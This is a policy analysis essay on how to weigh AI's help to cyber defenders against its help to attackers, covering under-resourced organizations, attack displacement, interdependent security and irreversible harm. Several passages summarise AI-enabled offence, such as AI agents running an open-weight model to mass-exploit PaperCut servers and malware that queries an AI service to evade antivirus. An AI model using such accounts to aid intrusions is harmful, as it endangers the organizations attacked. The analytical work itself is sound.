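Reliability problems also affect attackers to some degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attack agents that run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they have done and fail to recover from simple errors. People therefore still supervised most operations, as they do in defence. A failed attempt does a scammer little harm, but it may expose a spy who has spent months getting into a ministry.

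Attackers also differ in how much damage to bystanders they will accept, so the asymmetry argument is strongest when careless attackers face careful defenders. CNAS argues that unreliable AI particularly favors those who tolerate collateral damage. An intelligence service that wants to disable one factory without crashing hospital systems needs AI almost as reliable as a defender would need. According to Lohn, Western democracies also tend to put their offensive teams through more legal and bureaucratic checks than criminals face.

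Attackers' access to AI models is also limited. Hughes and colleagues found signs that safeguards on commercial models had limited some criminal uses. Attackers who depend on those models can also lose access without warning. For example, some experimental malware contacts an AI service while it runs to generate code that evades antivirus software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the provider can disable such malware by suspending the account, and that current models are too large to put inside the malware itself. Attackers can avoid the provider's control by running a downloadable model on their own computers, but the best of these are usually some months behind the best commercial models.

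Large defenders sometimes get the best models before anyone else, and some have put them to use quickly. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large US organizations with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In March 2026, before Anthropic announced the project, they published nearly twice as many vulnerabilities as their 2025 monthly average, and by June they published more than four times as many. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not get the model. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

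Attackers do not seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. Relative to the Chinese companies, the share of these companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Much of that fall may simply reflect the larger number of published flaws. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and doubling the number of published flaws halves the exploited share even if there are just as many attacks. The result is good evidence that attackers did not exploit the additional flaws, but weaker evidence that the companies' customers suffered fewer attacks. Mosk also could not observe when customers installed the fixes, and the Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules.

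Glasswing is a serious counterexample to the idea that defenders always adopt late, but it concerns a task where mistakes do little harm. When a model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, an engineer loses an hour or two, and no customer notices. The same company might still take a year to let that model block traffic or change a live database. To allow for slow adoption, an assessor should therefore set *w* separately for each task. Large software makers should get nearly full credit for searching their own code from the first weeks. Credit for automatic blocking and repair should depend on how often defenders let the tool act.

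## Defenders who lack the money or staff to benefit

A large company may wait a year before it lets an AI tool change a live system, but it will probably allow it eventually. A school district with one technician may never do so, because that person already spends the day fixing laptops. Attackers can use the same model against both. The model's benefit to defenders therefore depends on how many of them have the money and staff to use it.

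### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather ran security for a Swiss bank, where she had a large budget. When she took a similar job at the Texas Education Agency, it refused her request for $2,000, according to Raywood's *Crossing the Cybersecurity Poverty Line* (2023). As an industry analyst, she coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organization can't afford effective security. In *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), she found that $2,000 would buy mostly the oldest and least effective technology: a firewall, antivirus software, and a scanner that lists problems the organization has no money to fix.

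Cisco's *The Security Bottom Line* (2019) gives Nather's list of four things these organizations lack: budget, expertise, capability and influence. Capability means being able to carry out a change once someone has decided on it. Old, tangled systems often prevent this, a problem engineers call technical debt. Influence is mostly bargaining power over suppliers. A free AI model helps with some of these much more than others.

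An AI tool saves defenders the most money if its developer also covers the cost of running it. CNAS warns that the most capable AI may need so much computing that defenders can't afford to use it on all their systems, while attackers pay only for the systems they target. If a thorough scan costs $100 per system, for example, a district would pay $200,000 to scan all 2,000 of its systems, while an attacker who tries 20 would pay $2,000.

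A free model is also less useful without skilled staff. Nather made the same point about open-source software, which is free to download but expensive for a dentist's office where nobody can install or maintain it. AI might help more than earlier free tools because it can explain a problem in plain language and do part of the repair. According to a summary by Jisc, which provides technology services to British universities and colleges, Nather said in a later talk that a part-time administrator may have little use for an expert's dashboard and just needs to find a problem and fix it. An AI agent could suit that administrator well, but someone still has to connect it to the organization's systems and decide whether to trust its changes.

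Technical debt is harder to reduce. Nather wrote in 2011 that untangling old systems can double the cost of replacing them. She told Raywood that advice to patch more doesn't help if the scanner is too old to hold any more patches. If a model recommends a new server, the school still has to buy it.

Of the things poorly funded defenders lack, a free AI model helps least with bargaining power over suppliers. In Cisco's survey of about 80 security professionals, 38% of organizations that spent at least $1 million a year on security could always add security terms to a supplier's contract, compared with 17% of those that spent under $250,000. A small clinic that uses AI to find a flaw in its records software still depends on the supplier to fix it.

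Size is only a rough guide to which organizations are below the line. Only 7% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 employees told Cisco they could afford all of the minimum security they needed, compared with 19% of smaller ones. The survey didn't cover organizations with fewer than 250 employees, so it leaves out most schools and clinics. A single year's budget cuts can also be enough to push an organization below the line, according to *Falling Off the Edge, and How to Help* (Nather, 2025).

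### Organizations that attackers used to leave alone

Many organizations with poor security have come to little harm so far. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone call organizations "trailing-edge" if they rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They argue that these organizations escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce. A person had to choose a target, break in and find something worth stealing, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people who could do this. Many of those people had well-paid legitimate jobs, and the threat of arrest deterred others.

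AI weakens several limits on attackers. Agents can do much of the work, and beginners can attempt attacks that used to require years of study. Investigators may also lose clues to an attacker's identity, such as reused code and regular working hours.

Suppose it takes a skilled person two days, worth $1,000, to break into a small firm, and the attack brings in $300 on average, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to $30, the firm becomes a profitable target, even though its defenses and data haven't changed. The real fall in cost may be smaller, since the attacker still has to negotiate a ransom or find a buyer for the data.

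Some people think attackers deliberately spare most targets to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone argue that this restraint gets harder to maintain as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, for example, said it had not intended to cause the panic buying of gasoline that followed in the American South.

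Some trailing-edge organizations could afford better security. The credit bureau Equifax had a security executive and regular audits. In 2017 it missed one old server when it patched a known flaw, and attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory of the company's systems, which might have revealed the server. AI could now help compile such an inventory, but Equifax had failed to act on the audit's recommendation. Subsidies help organizations that can't pay for security, but a company like Equifax may need regulation or legal liability to make it act.

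Delaying repairs can even be rational for a company, because its customers suffer much of the harm from a data leak. Murphy and Stone argue against waiting because repairs can take years, and after a wave of attacks every company would be trying to hire the same few experts.

They use British government figures to show how common weak security is. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and interior ministry (the Home Office), has newer figures.

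| Security measure | Businesses, 2024/25 | Businesses, 2025/26 | Charities, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of applying updates within two weeks | 32% | 34% | 20% |
| Two-factor authentication | 40% | 47% | 38% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 19% | 17% |

Businesses with fewer than ten employees are the furthest behind. Only 14% of them trained their staff, compared with 84% of large businesses. The person most responsible for security had an IT job in just 3% of the smallest businesses.

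The survey shows no increase in attacks yet. As in the previous year, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, and the share reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Large businesses were more likely than the smallest to report a breach or attack (69% against 42%). Among businesses that had one, the median cost of the most disruptive incident was zero. These results fit the claim that attackers have mostly spared small organizations, although a firm with no IT staff may not notice an intruder. The survey can't test Murphy and Stone's prediction that AI will change this, because the interviews ended in December 2025, before models could reliably write exploits.

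### The PaperCut campaign

Schools, offices and libraries use a program called PaperCut to track and charge for printing. On August 27, 2026, its maker published a security advisory about flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian started working on exploits for those flaws. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a network of decoy systems, was already tracking one of the attacker's machines.

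The attacker broke into their first real server, in Australia, within four hours and had full control of the victim's network about two hours later. The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents broke into at least 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries, and GreyNoise identified 395 of the affected organizations.

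The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, so it cannot take them back from attackers. They ran it through Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but did not use OpenAI's models.

Education accounted for 204 of the 440 servers, or 46%. GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut. In its figures, schools also don't appear to have been much worse than other victims at resisting the attacker once it was inside. The agents collected credentials from 63% of the education servers and 64% of the rest. They gained full control of 12 victims' networks, seven of them in education, including one American high school where this took seven minutes.

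The campaign is therefore only weak evidence that schools have worse security than other PaperCut customers, but it supports Murphy and Stone's argument about scarce attackers. Many of these victims would probably not have been worth a skilled intruder's time individually. Mass attacks existed before AI, such as the WannaCry malware, which spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017. In the PaperCut case, AI added the ability to explore each victim's network separately and try to take it over.

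The break-ins ended six days after the advisory. A business whose policy was to apply updates within two weeks could have followed it and still lost control of its server.

Ordinary defenses did help. A Cloudflare firewall stopped the attacker in at least one case, and in most cases GreyNoise never saw the attacker gain full control of the victim's network. But some victims may just have been lucky. GreyNoise found that the attacker left some of them alone for days before following up. AI had made it quick to break in, but the attacker apparently did not have time to exploit every victim. GreyNoise does not know whether the aim was to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to someone else.

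### What an average hides

An assessor who measures defensive uplift as an average can badly overstate the protection it gives. Suppose every organization starts with the same risk. AI then makes 20% of them ten times safer and does nothing for the other 80%. The mean safety factor is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

which sounds as if breaches should fall by almost two thirds. But the number of breaches depends on each organization's remaining risk, which is one divided by its safety factor. Total breaches, as a share of the original number, are

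0.2 × 1/10 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82

so they fall by only 18%. The table compares this with other ways of distributing the gains. The last column assumes that AI also makes attackers twice as effective against everyone.

| Who becomes safer | Mean safety factor | Change in breaches | Change if attackers also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% become ten times safer | 2.8 | −18% | +64% |
| 20% become 100 times safer | 20.8 | −20% | +60% |
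| The other 80% become twice as safe | 1.8 | −40% | +20% |
| All become 2.8 times safer | 2.8 | −64% | −29% |

Better tools for the best-protected fifth soon stop making a difference, because that fifth accounted for only 20% of breaches to begin with. A modest improvement for everyone else prevents twice as many breaches. In the first row, the mean safety factor is 2.8 and attackers become twice as effective. Breaches rise by 64%, even before any attackers switch to the unprotected organizations, although an assessor who compared those two numbers would expect breaches to fall.

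The calculation changes if the organizations that benefit faced most of the risk. If the 20% that adopt AI used to suffer 80% of all breaches, making them ten times safer cuts total breaches by 72%. Large British businesses report attacks more often than small ones, but small businesses are so numerous that they still make up most of the victims.

Some breaches do far more damage than others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most organizations in the program, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Protecting a few such organizations could prevent more harm than protecting thousands of dentists' offices, even if it prevents far fewer breaches. Anyone assessing a defensive gain therefore has to decide first whether to count breaches, money or people affected.

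### Protection that comes from someone else

Small organizations may benefit from AI without using it, because they run software that larger companies write. Murphy and Stone accept that when a leading company finds and patches more flaws in its products, customers with weak security also gain once they get the patches. In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, many of them suppliers whose code other organizations rely on. Anthropic said earlier partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

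This works best when the supplier also installs the fix. PaperCut sells a cloud version too, but the campaign hit servers that customers ran themselves. A school that used the cloud version did not need anyone to notice the advisory. For this reason, Nather has long recommended moving to modern, centrally run systems, though the move takes money and time.

Patching works badly when a fix has to pass through several suppliers. After Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed private data on web servers, was discovered, companies that ran their own web servers could upgrade quickly. Those with the same code inside an industrial control system or a network device had to wait for its maker to rebuild and test the product. That took weeks, and some makers had gone out of business, so their customers never got a fix.

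Suppliers' improvements also don't cover everything. Murphy and Stone point out that code review works in much the same way everywhere, because programmers use relatively few languages. An AI that detects intruders or keeps an inventory has to be fitted to each organization's mix of systems, at the customer's expense. Weak defenders should therefore get a reasonable share of AI's benefits in finding flaws, but much less of those in detecting intruders.

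A managed service can provide some of this detection. Suppose a security analyst costs $120,000 a year. No small clinic can afford to hire one, but 40 clinics could share one for $3,000 each. If AI lets the analyst look after four times as many clinics, the price falls to $750 per clinic. AI would then lower the security poverty line without any clinic having to learn to use it.

Many small businesses already buy help of this kind. DSIT and the Home Office found that 64% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees had an external security provider, and that the share among smaller ones rose from 39% to 44% in a year. Only a quarter of charities had one. Outsiders who respond to an attack still need someone inside who knows the network. Providers are also targets. IT companies and print resellers owned 25 of the servers in the PaperCut campaign, and an intruder in a provider's network may be able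 to reach its customers.

Small organizations can also pool their bargaining power. Nather advises them to make joint demands of shared suppliers through industry associations or groups that exchange information about threats. A supplier can easily ignore one clinic that asks for two-factor authentication, but would find it harder to refuse several hundred.

### What support programs delivered in 2026

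AI companies and charities started several programs for weak defenders in 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the largest, which the company announced on September 3. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its security models, plus training and technical support, for groups such as utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. It wants them to use this access within about six months. The following week, OpenAI announced that verified state, local and tribal governments can also get its standard security access at half price.

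Organizations have to apply, qualify and find someone to do the work before the promised help can protect them. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns applicants that registering interest doesn't guarantee funding or access. The company also says that access to capable models is useful only with training and support, so it is working with MS-ISAC, which shares security information among American state and local governments, to train a first group of public bodies and water utilities. Many local governments have fewer than five security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and changes in federal support for MS-ISAC have left them with more responsibility for their own defense.

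OpenAI says that after attacks on American water systems earlier in the year, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. It says state and utility teams used this support to check code and settings, write patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water kept running. It does not say how many utilities took part.

Water utilities have attracted the most attention from other programs too. The Water Watch Center, which offers free security help, opened in August after attacks linked to Iran. By November 23, more than 100 water systems had contacted it and utilities in 26 states had signed up (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so roughly one in 500 had contacted the center after three months. That is a reasonable start for a new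 charity, but it reaches far too few systems to change the national risk.

Two other water programs were at an earlier stage. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer group, planned to pay security companies to protect rural utilities. It was still looking for grants in August, and its founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). Timothy Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency, had also called for federal intervention in April, arguing that AI would hit poorly funded sectors hardest (Sabin, 2026, *Future of Cybersecurity*). In Texas, a six-month pilot is giving utilities free AI tools, security tests and expert help. *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the pilot on September 1, so full results are unlikely before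 early 2027.

AI tools may not even address the utilities' most urgent problems. Water utilities share information about threats through WaterISAC, whose director said the sector's main weaknesses include control equipment exposed to the internet, insecure connections through outside contractors and poor security habits at smaller utilities (Starks, 2026, *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*). A utility can often deal with exposed equipment by disconnecting it, which needs a technician more than a model that finds flaws in code.

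Open-source projects are easier to help at scale, because fixing one can protect everyone who uses it. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, paid outside specialists to audit vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They had finished by October.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cautions in a passage quoted by Raywood that money and free expertise may also fail to fix badly designed technology or poor incentives. The number of organizations that need help is another obstacle. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, but as of June it had admitted about 200 organizations to Project Glasswing. The published results of these programs are mostly counts of sign-ups, credits and flaws found. To judge whether the programs reduced harm, an assessor would need to know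 how many organizations fixed weaknesses they would otherwise have left open.

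## Attacks that move to unprotected targets

If a support program secures one water utility, an attacker may break into another. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that offenders respond to a prevention measure by committing crimes elsewhere or in another way. If enough attacks move, AI tools that protect some organizations can leave the total number of breaches unchanged and the remaining organizations worse off.

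*Defining Displacement*, a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five things an offender can change: the target, the place, the time, the method and the kind of crime. An extortionist who can't get past one hospital's firewall might try another hospital, look for victims in another country, wait for a holiday weekend, or phone an employee and ask for a password. He might also switch from extortion to selling stolen card numbers.

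Protection can also reduce crime against people who never received it, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Burglars who hear that police are watching one street may avoid the next one too, because they don't know where the patrols end.

### How much displacement can undo

Suppose attackers make 100 attacks a year, spread evenly over 100 organizations. Half succeed, causing 50 breaches. AI tools then protect 80 of the organizations, so that only 10% of attacks on them succeed.

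| Share of attacks on protected organizations that move | Attacks on the 80 protected | Attacks on the 20 unprotected | Total breaches | Breaches per unprotected organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Half | 40 | 60 | 34 | 1.5 |
| All | 0 | 100 | 50 | 2.5 |

The tools prevent 32 breaches without displacement, 16 if half the attacks move, and none if all of them do. In the last row, the total is the same as before, but all 50 breaches fall on a fifth of the organizations, often those that lacked the money or staff to use the tools. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, for instance by concentrating crime on fewer victims.

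The table assumes that attackers gain as much from breaching an organization a second time as from the first. If they gain only from the first breach, displacement matters much less. When every attack moves, each unprotected organization faces five attacks, and about 19 of the 20 are breached at least once. Without displacement there would have been 18 victims. The increase is small because few unprotected organizations are left to breach for the first time.

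### Evidence from crime prevention

Displacement is less common than critics of crime prevention often assume. In a 2009 study, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to make particular crimes harder to commit. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that the evaluations checked for side effects 572 times and found displacement in 26% of those checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

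| What could change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion tied overall only because of the checks for place, which make up almost half the total. For every other form, displacement was more common than diffusion. This weakens the comparison with cybersecurity, where place matters least because an attacker can reach a server in another country as easily as one nearby.

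These percentages show how often researchers noticed displacement, not how many crimes moved. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the two effects. In these studies, when crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the project had achieved. Researchers may also have missed some displacement, since offenders can move to places with no data or switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

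According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives, and whether suitable targets are within reach. If the local supermarket installs better security, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one, but a career criminal who wants money is more likely to look for another victim. Even so, when Sweden introduced new identification procedures that greatly reduced check fraud, researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes.

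Online attackers still have to know how to attack the alternative target. The PaperCut attacker could use the same exploits against a school in any country, but would have needed different ones for a school that used other printing software.

### Visible and hidden protection

Two studies of Lojack, a car-tracking device, suggest that whether crime moves to unprotected targets depends on whether criminals can tell who is protected. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, and police can switch it on remotely after a theft to find the car. In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that Lojack's arrival was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, a smaller fall in the rest of the state, and little change in other crimes.

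The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports an estimate that every three Lojacks installed in a central city prevented one theft a year. Thieves were three times as likely to be arrested if the stolen car had a Lojack, and in Los Angeles the device led to the breakup of 53 workshops that stripped stolen cars for parts.

In Mexico, Ford put Lojack into certain new models in four states and advertised it heavily, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to compare the risk before and after. Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, so roughly 18% of the thefts deterred in the Lojack states moved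 elsewhere. The paper found no clear increase in thefts of other models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular car.

If 18% of the attacks in the earlier example moved, there would be about 24 breaches instead of 18. That is still less than half the original 50.

Hidden protection, by contrast, lowers the attacker's chances everywhere. If attackers in the example can't tell which 80 organizations have the tools, every attack has an 18% chance of success instead of 50%, and choosing another target doesn't help. Some attackers may decide that 18% is too low and stop. If a quarter of attacks stop, breaches at the 20 unprotected organizations fall from 10 to 7.5, even though their own security hasn't changed.

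Computer networks have both visible and hidden protection. An attacker can often tell from outside which version of a program a server is running, or whether a login page asks for a second factor. Monitoring and decoys are harder to see. But hidden protection deters people only if they lose something by running into it. Lojack got thieves arrested, whereas an attacker in another country who sets off an alarm may lose only that attempt. Hidden protection therefore probably benefits others less online, unless the defender shares what the alarm revealed so that others can block the same attack.

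Visibility also affects people's incentive to buy protection. Someone who buys a visible lock gets the benefit, partly by diverting burglars to the neighbors. By contrast, Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers of Lojack, a hidden car tracker, received less than 10% of its total benefit, so too few people bought it. An assessor who asks companies how much an AI tool has reduced attacks on them will therefore tend to overestimate the social value of visible defenses and underestimate that of hidden ones.

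### Terrorists who changed their methods

Research on terrorism has found much more displacement. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how a policy against one kind of attack affected the others. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Stronger embassy security reduced attacks in which terrorists seized a building and held hostages, but in the long run it also led to more assassinations.

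CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program evaluations, describes a 2006 review that combined five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security meant about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant.

This is the strongest evidence that displacement can cancel a successful defense, but it is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because four of the five used data from the same two decades and so largely describe the same events. A combined effect that is not statistically significant could also be a real improvement too small to detect. Counting attacks gives the hijacking of a full airliner the same weight as the murder of one person, so the harm may have fallen even if the number of attacks did not.

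In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders explains the switching as ordinary economics. Terrorist groups have limited resources, and when one kind of attack comes to require more, they turn to similar kinds, as a business would. Unlike casual shoplifters, they are strongly committed, and they can pursue the same political aim in several ways.

### How ransomware groups choose victims

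Ransomware groups, which extort money by locking or stealing a victim's data, are also committed and short of skilled labor, and they too can get what they want from many different victims. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2012 study by Cormac Herley, who concluded that attackers choose targets where a successful exploit is likely to bring in money. Weak security alone doesn't make an organization attractive. In the British survey described earlier, large businesses reported attacks more often than the smallest ones despite having better protection, though they may also be better at noticing attacks.

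Murphy and Stone also point to research on the internal operations of Conti, a large ransomware group. Conti advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training, which suggests that it would have attacked more companies if it had had more staff. A group like this has more possible victims than it can handle, so protecting one company probably sends it to the next on its list. The value of that protection to society depends on which company comes next. The group may have to settle for a less profitable victim, or waste time on another well-protected one.

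Ransomware groups also change methods. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the group Cl0p was once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, but increasingly just steals it. Better backups could explain the change, because they let a victim recover from encryption but don't help against a threat to publish stolen files. Another possible reason is that stealing alone is less work. If backups were the reason, an AI tool that restores encrypted systems faster would prevent less harm than tests of its speed suggest.

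### Well-protected companies with weak partners

A spy who wants one ministry's email will not settle for another's, but may get in through a company that supplies the ministry's software, which makes a weak organization a route to a strong one. The economists Kunreuther and Heal studied how such links between organizations affect the decision to buy protection in *Interdependent Security* (2003). Their main example is airline baggage. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* explains that an airline that screens its own passengers' bags perfectly can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

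Suppose a company has a 20% chance each year of a direct break-in, which would cost it $1 million. Protection costs $150,000 a year and stops every direct break-in, but not intruders who arrive through a partner's network. Each unprotected partner adds a 10% chance of that, and a second breach in the same year does no further damage. With *n* unprotected partners, the company's own protection saves it, on average,

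$1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.9^n

Protection is worth $200,000 a year to the company if all its partners have protection, about $146,000 if three do not, and about $70,000 if ten do not. The value falls because unprotected partners make the company more likely to suffer a breach even if it protects itself. Kunreuther and Heal found cases where a company has almost no reason to buy protection once enough others go without it.

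Four such companies, all connected to one another, could stably end up with either all of them protected or none. If three buy protection, it costs the fourth $150,000 and gains it $200,000, so the fourth buys it too. If none does, buying it would gain a company only $146,000, so all four stay unprotected, even though each then loses about $417,000 a year on average. Kunreuther and Heal found this pattern over a wide range of costs and risks.

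A small defensive uplift could therefore have a large effect. If AI lowered the cost of protection from $150,000 to $140,000, each of the four companies would buy it whatever the others did, and the breaches in this example would stop. But AI could also make it easier for intruders to move from one company's network to the next. If each unprotected partner added a 20% chance of a breach instead of 10%, a company with three unprotected partners would gain only about $102,000 from protecting itself, so it would not buy protection even at $140,000.

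Companies can also limit what an intruder gains by breaking into a partner. Murphy and Stone describe leading technology companies that run "zero-trust" networks, which require even internal systems and staff to prove they should have access. A large customer might also find it cheaper to pay for a small supplier's security than to strengthen its own. Protecting one of these linked companies makes its partners safer, but it would also put them at greater risk if attackers moved to them instead. Which effect is larger depends on whether the attacker wants any victim or a particular one.

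### When attackers no longer have to choose

Attacks move to unprotected targets only because attackers can't attack everyone and have to choose. If AI ends the shortage of skilled attackers that Murphy and Stone describe, attackers could try every organization, and protecting one would no longer divert attacks to another.

Suppose there are now 1,000 organizations, and 800 of them have protection. As before, an attack succeeds 10% of the time against protected organizations and 50% of the time against the rest. Attackers can see which organizations are unprotected and attack those first. They attack each organization at most once a year.

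| Attacks possible per year | Breaches if nobody had protection | Breaches with 800 protected | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 500 | 250 | 130 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 64% |

When attackers can make only 100 attacks, protecting 800 of 1,000 organizations prevents no breaches, because attackers can target the other 200. When they can attack all 1,000, the same protection prevents 64% of breaches. Displacement therefore reduces the benefit of defense when attackers are short of capacity, but this effect weakens as AI relieves the shortage. Even with the protection in place, breaches still rise from 50 to 180 as attackers gain capacity, and every unprotected organization now faces an attack.

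*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* measures this growth as volume uplift, which is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year with AI, divided by the same product without AI. If AI doubles the number of attackers and each makes 1.5 times as many attempts, volume uplift is 3. In the first example, where protection cut breaches from 50 to 18, a volume uplift of 3 would raise them to 54 even if no attacks moved to other targets. If half the attacks on protected organizations also moved, a volume uplift of about 1.5 would be enough to cancel the benefit.

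The paper's own estimates do not support the idea that attackers' capacity is becoming unlimited. It models nine kinds of attack, and the number of attempts per attacker is not the main reason AI increases harm in any of them. The estimators expected attackers to limit their attempts because they lacked infrastructure and because more attempts would attract more police attention. The total number of attempts still rose in most of the models, with the largest increases in phishing and data breaches. This was partly because AI drew in new attackers.

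The paper also looks for target uplift, where AI lets attackers who used to go after small victims take on larger and often better-defended ones. This is the reverse of displacement toward weaker targets. In the ransomware models, more attackers go after small companies but the number going after large ones changes little, so there is no clear sign of target uplift. For attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure, the number of attackers pursuing large targets rises faster than the number pursuing small ones, especially with more capable AI. But successful attacks still increase less on large infrastructure than on small.

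These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, while a language model playing five experts supplied them for the rest. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk. The paper reflects the state of the art in October 2025, before AI models could reliably write exploits. Because the risk models hold defenses fixed, they can't show whether new protection at large companies would push attackers toward small ones.

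Attackers may also run short of capacity later in an attack, as the PaperCut attacker apparently did after breaking in. Such attackers can get into more networks than they can rob, so they have to choose which ones to rob. Defenses that slow them inside one network could then send them to another they already have access to.

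## Irreversible harm and widely spread benefits

The calculations so far have counted every breach alike, whether or not the victim recovered. A company can usually restore its files, fix the flaw and have better defenses the following year, but no later improvement brings back people who die in an epidemic. Objections to symmetric crediting based on irreversible harm often conflate four arguments: that the loss may be very large, that it may prevent later gains, that waiting might reveal how likely it is, and that the victims may get nothing from better defense.

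In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the law professor Cass Sunstein proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense. For example, nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. He suggests that people who call a harm irreversible usually mean either that it takes away choices they might want later or that it destroys something unique.

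### Large losses and lost futures

If an assessor measures both effects in lives, irreversibility alone is no reason to set *w* below 1, because a death caused and a death prevented are equally permanent. A life saved by better defense then offsets a life lost to better attacks, provided the assessor counts the whole loss.

Suppose a model causes 5 units of harm a year for two years, while attackers have the advantage, and then 5 units of benefit a year for twenty years. The net benefit is 90 units. With a 10% chance that an attack at the end of the second year wipes out all the later benefits, the expected net benefit is still 80 units. If the attack would also destroy other things people value, worth 2,000 units, the expected total falls to −120.

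By an ordinary expected-value calculation, this release is not worth making once the full loss is included. An assessor who counted only the damage in the first two years and the benefits afterward would have approved it. Defenders' long-run gains are worth less if society might not get through the early period intact.

Small risks of this kind also add up. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a loss from which nobody recovers, the chance of getting through a hundred releases without such a loss is only 37%.

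### The value of waiting to learn

Irreversibility can change a decision when people could learn more before making it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes this for land that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model.

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that a release helps defenders more than attackers, in which case it is worth +10 in each of two periods. If it helps attackers more, it is worth −10 in each period. Everyone learns which is true after the first period. Before then, the expected value of a release is 2 per period (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10).

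| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release irreversibly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Release, and withdraw if the news is bad | 2 | 6 | 8 |

A developer that waits gets nothing at first and then releases the model only if the news is good, which is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10). A developer that simply netted benefits against harms would choose the irreversible release because its average value, 4, is more than zero, even though waiting is worth more.

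Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for the value of learning. In simplified notation it is

option value = E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

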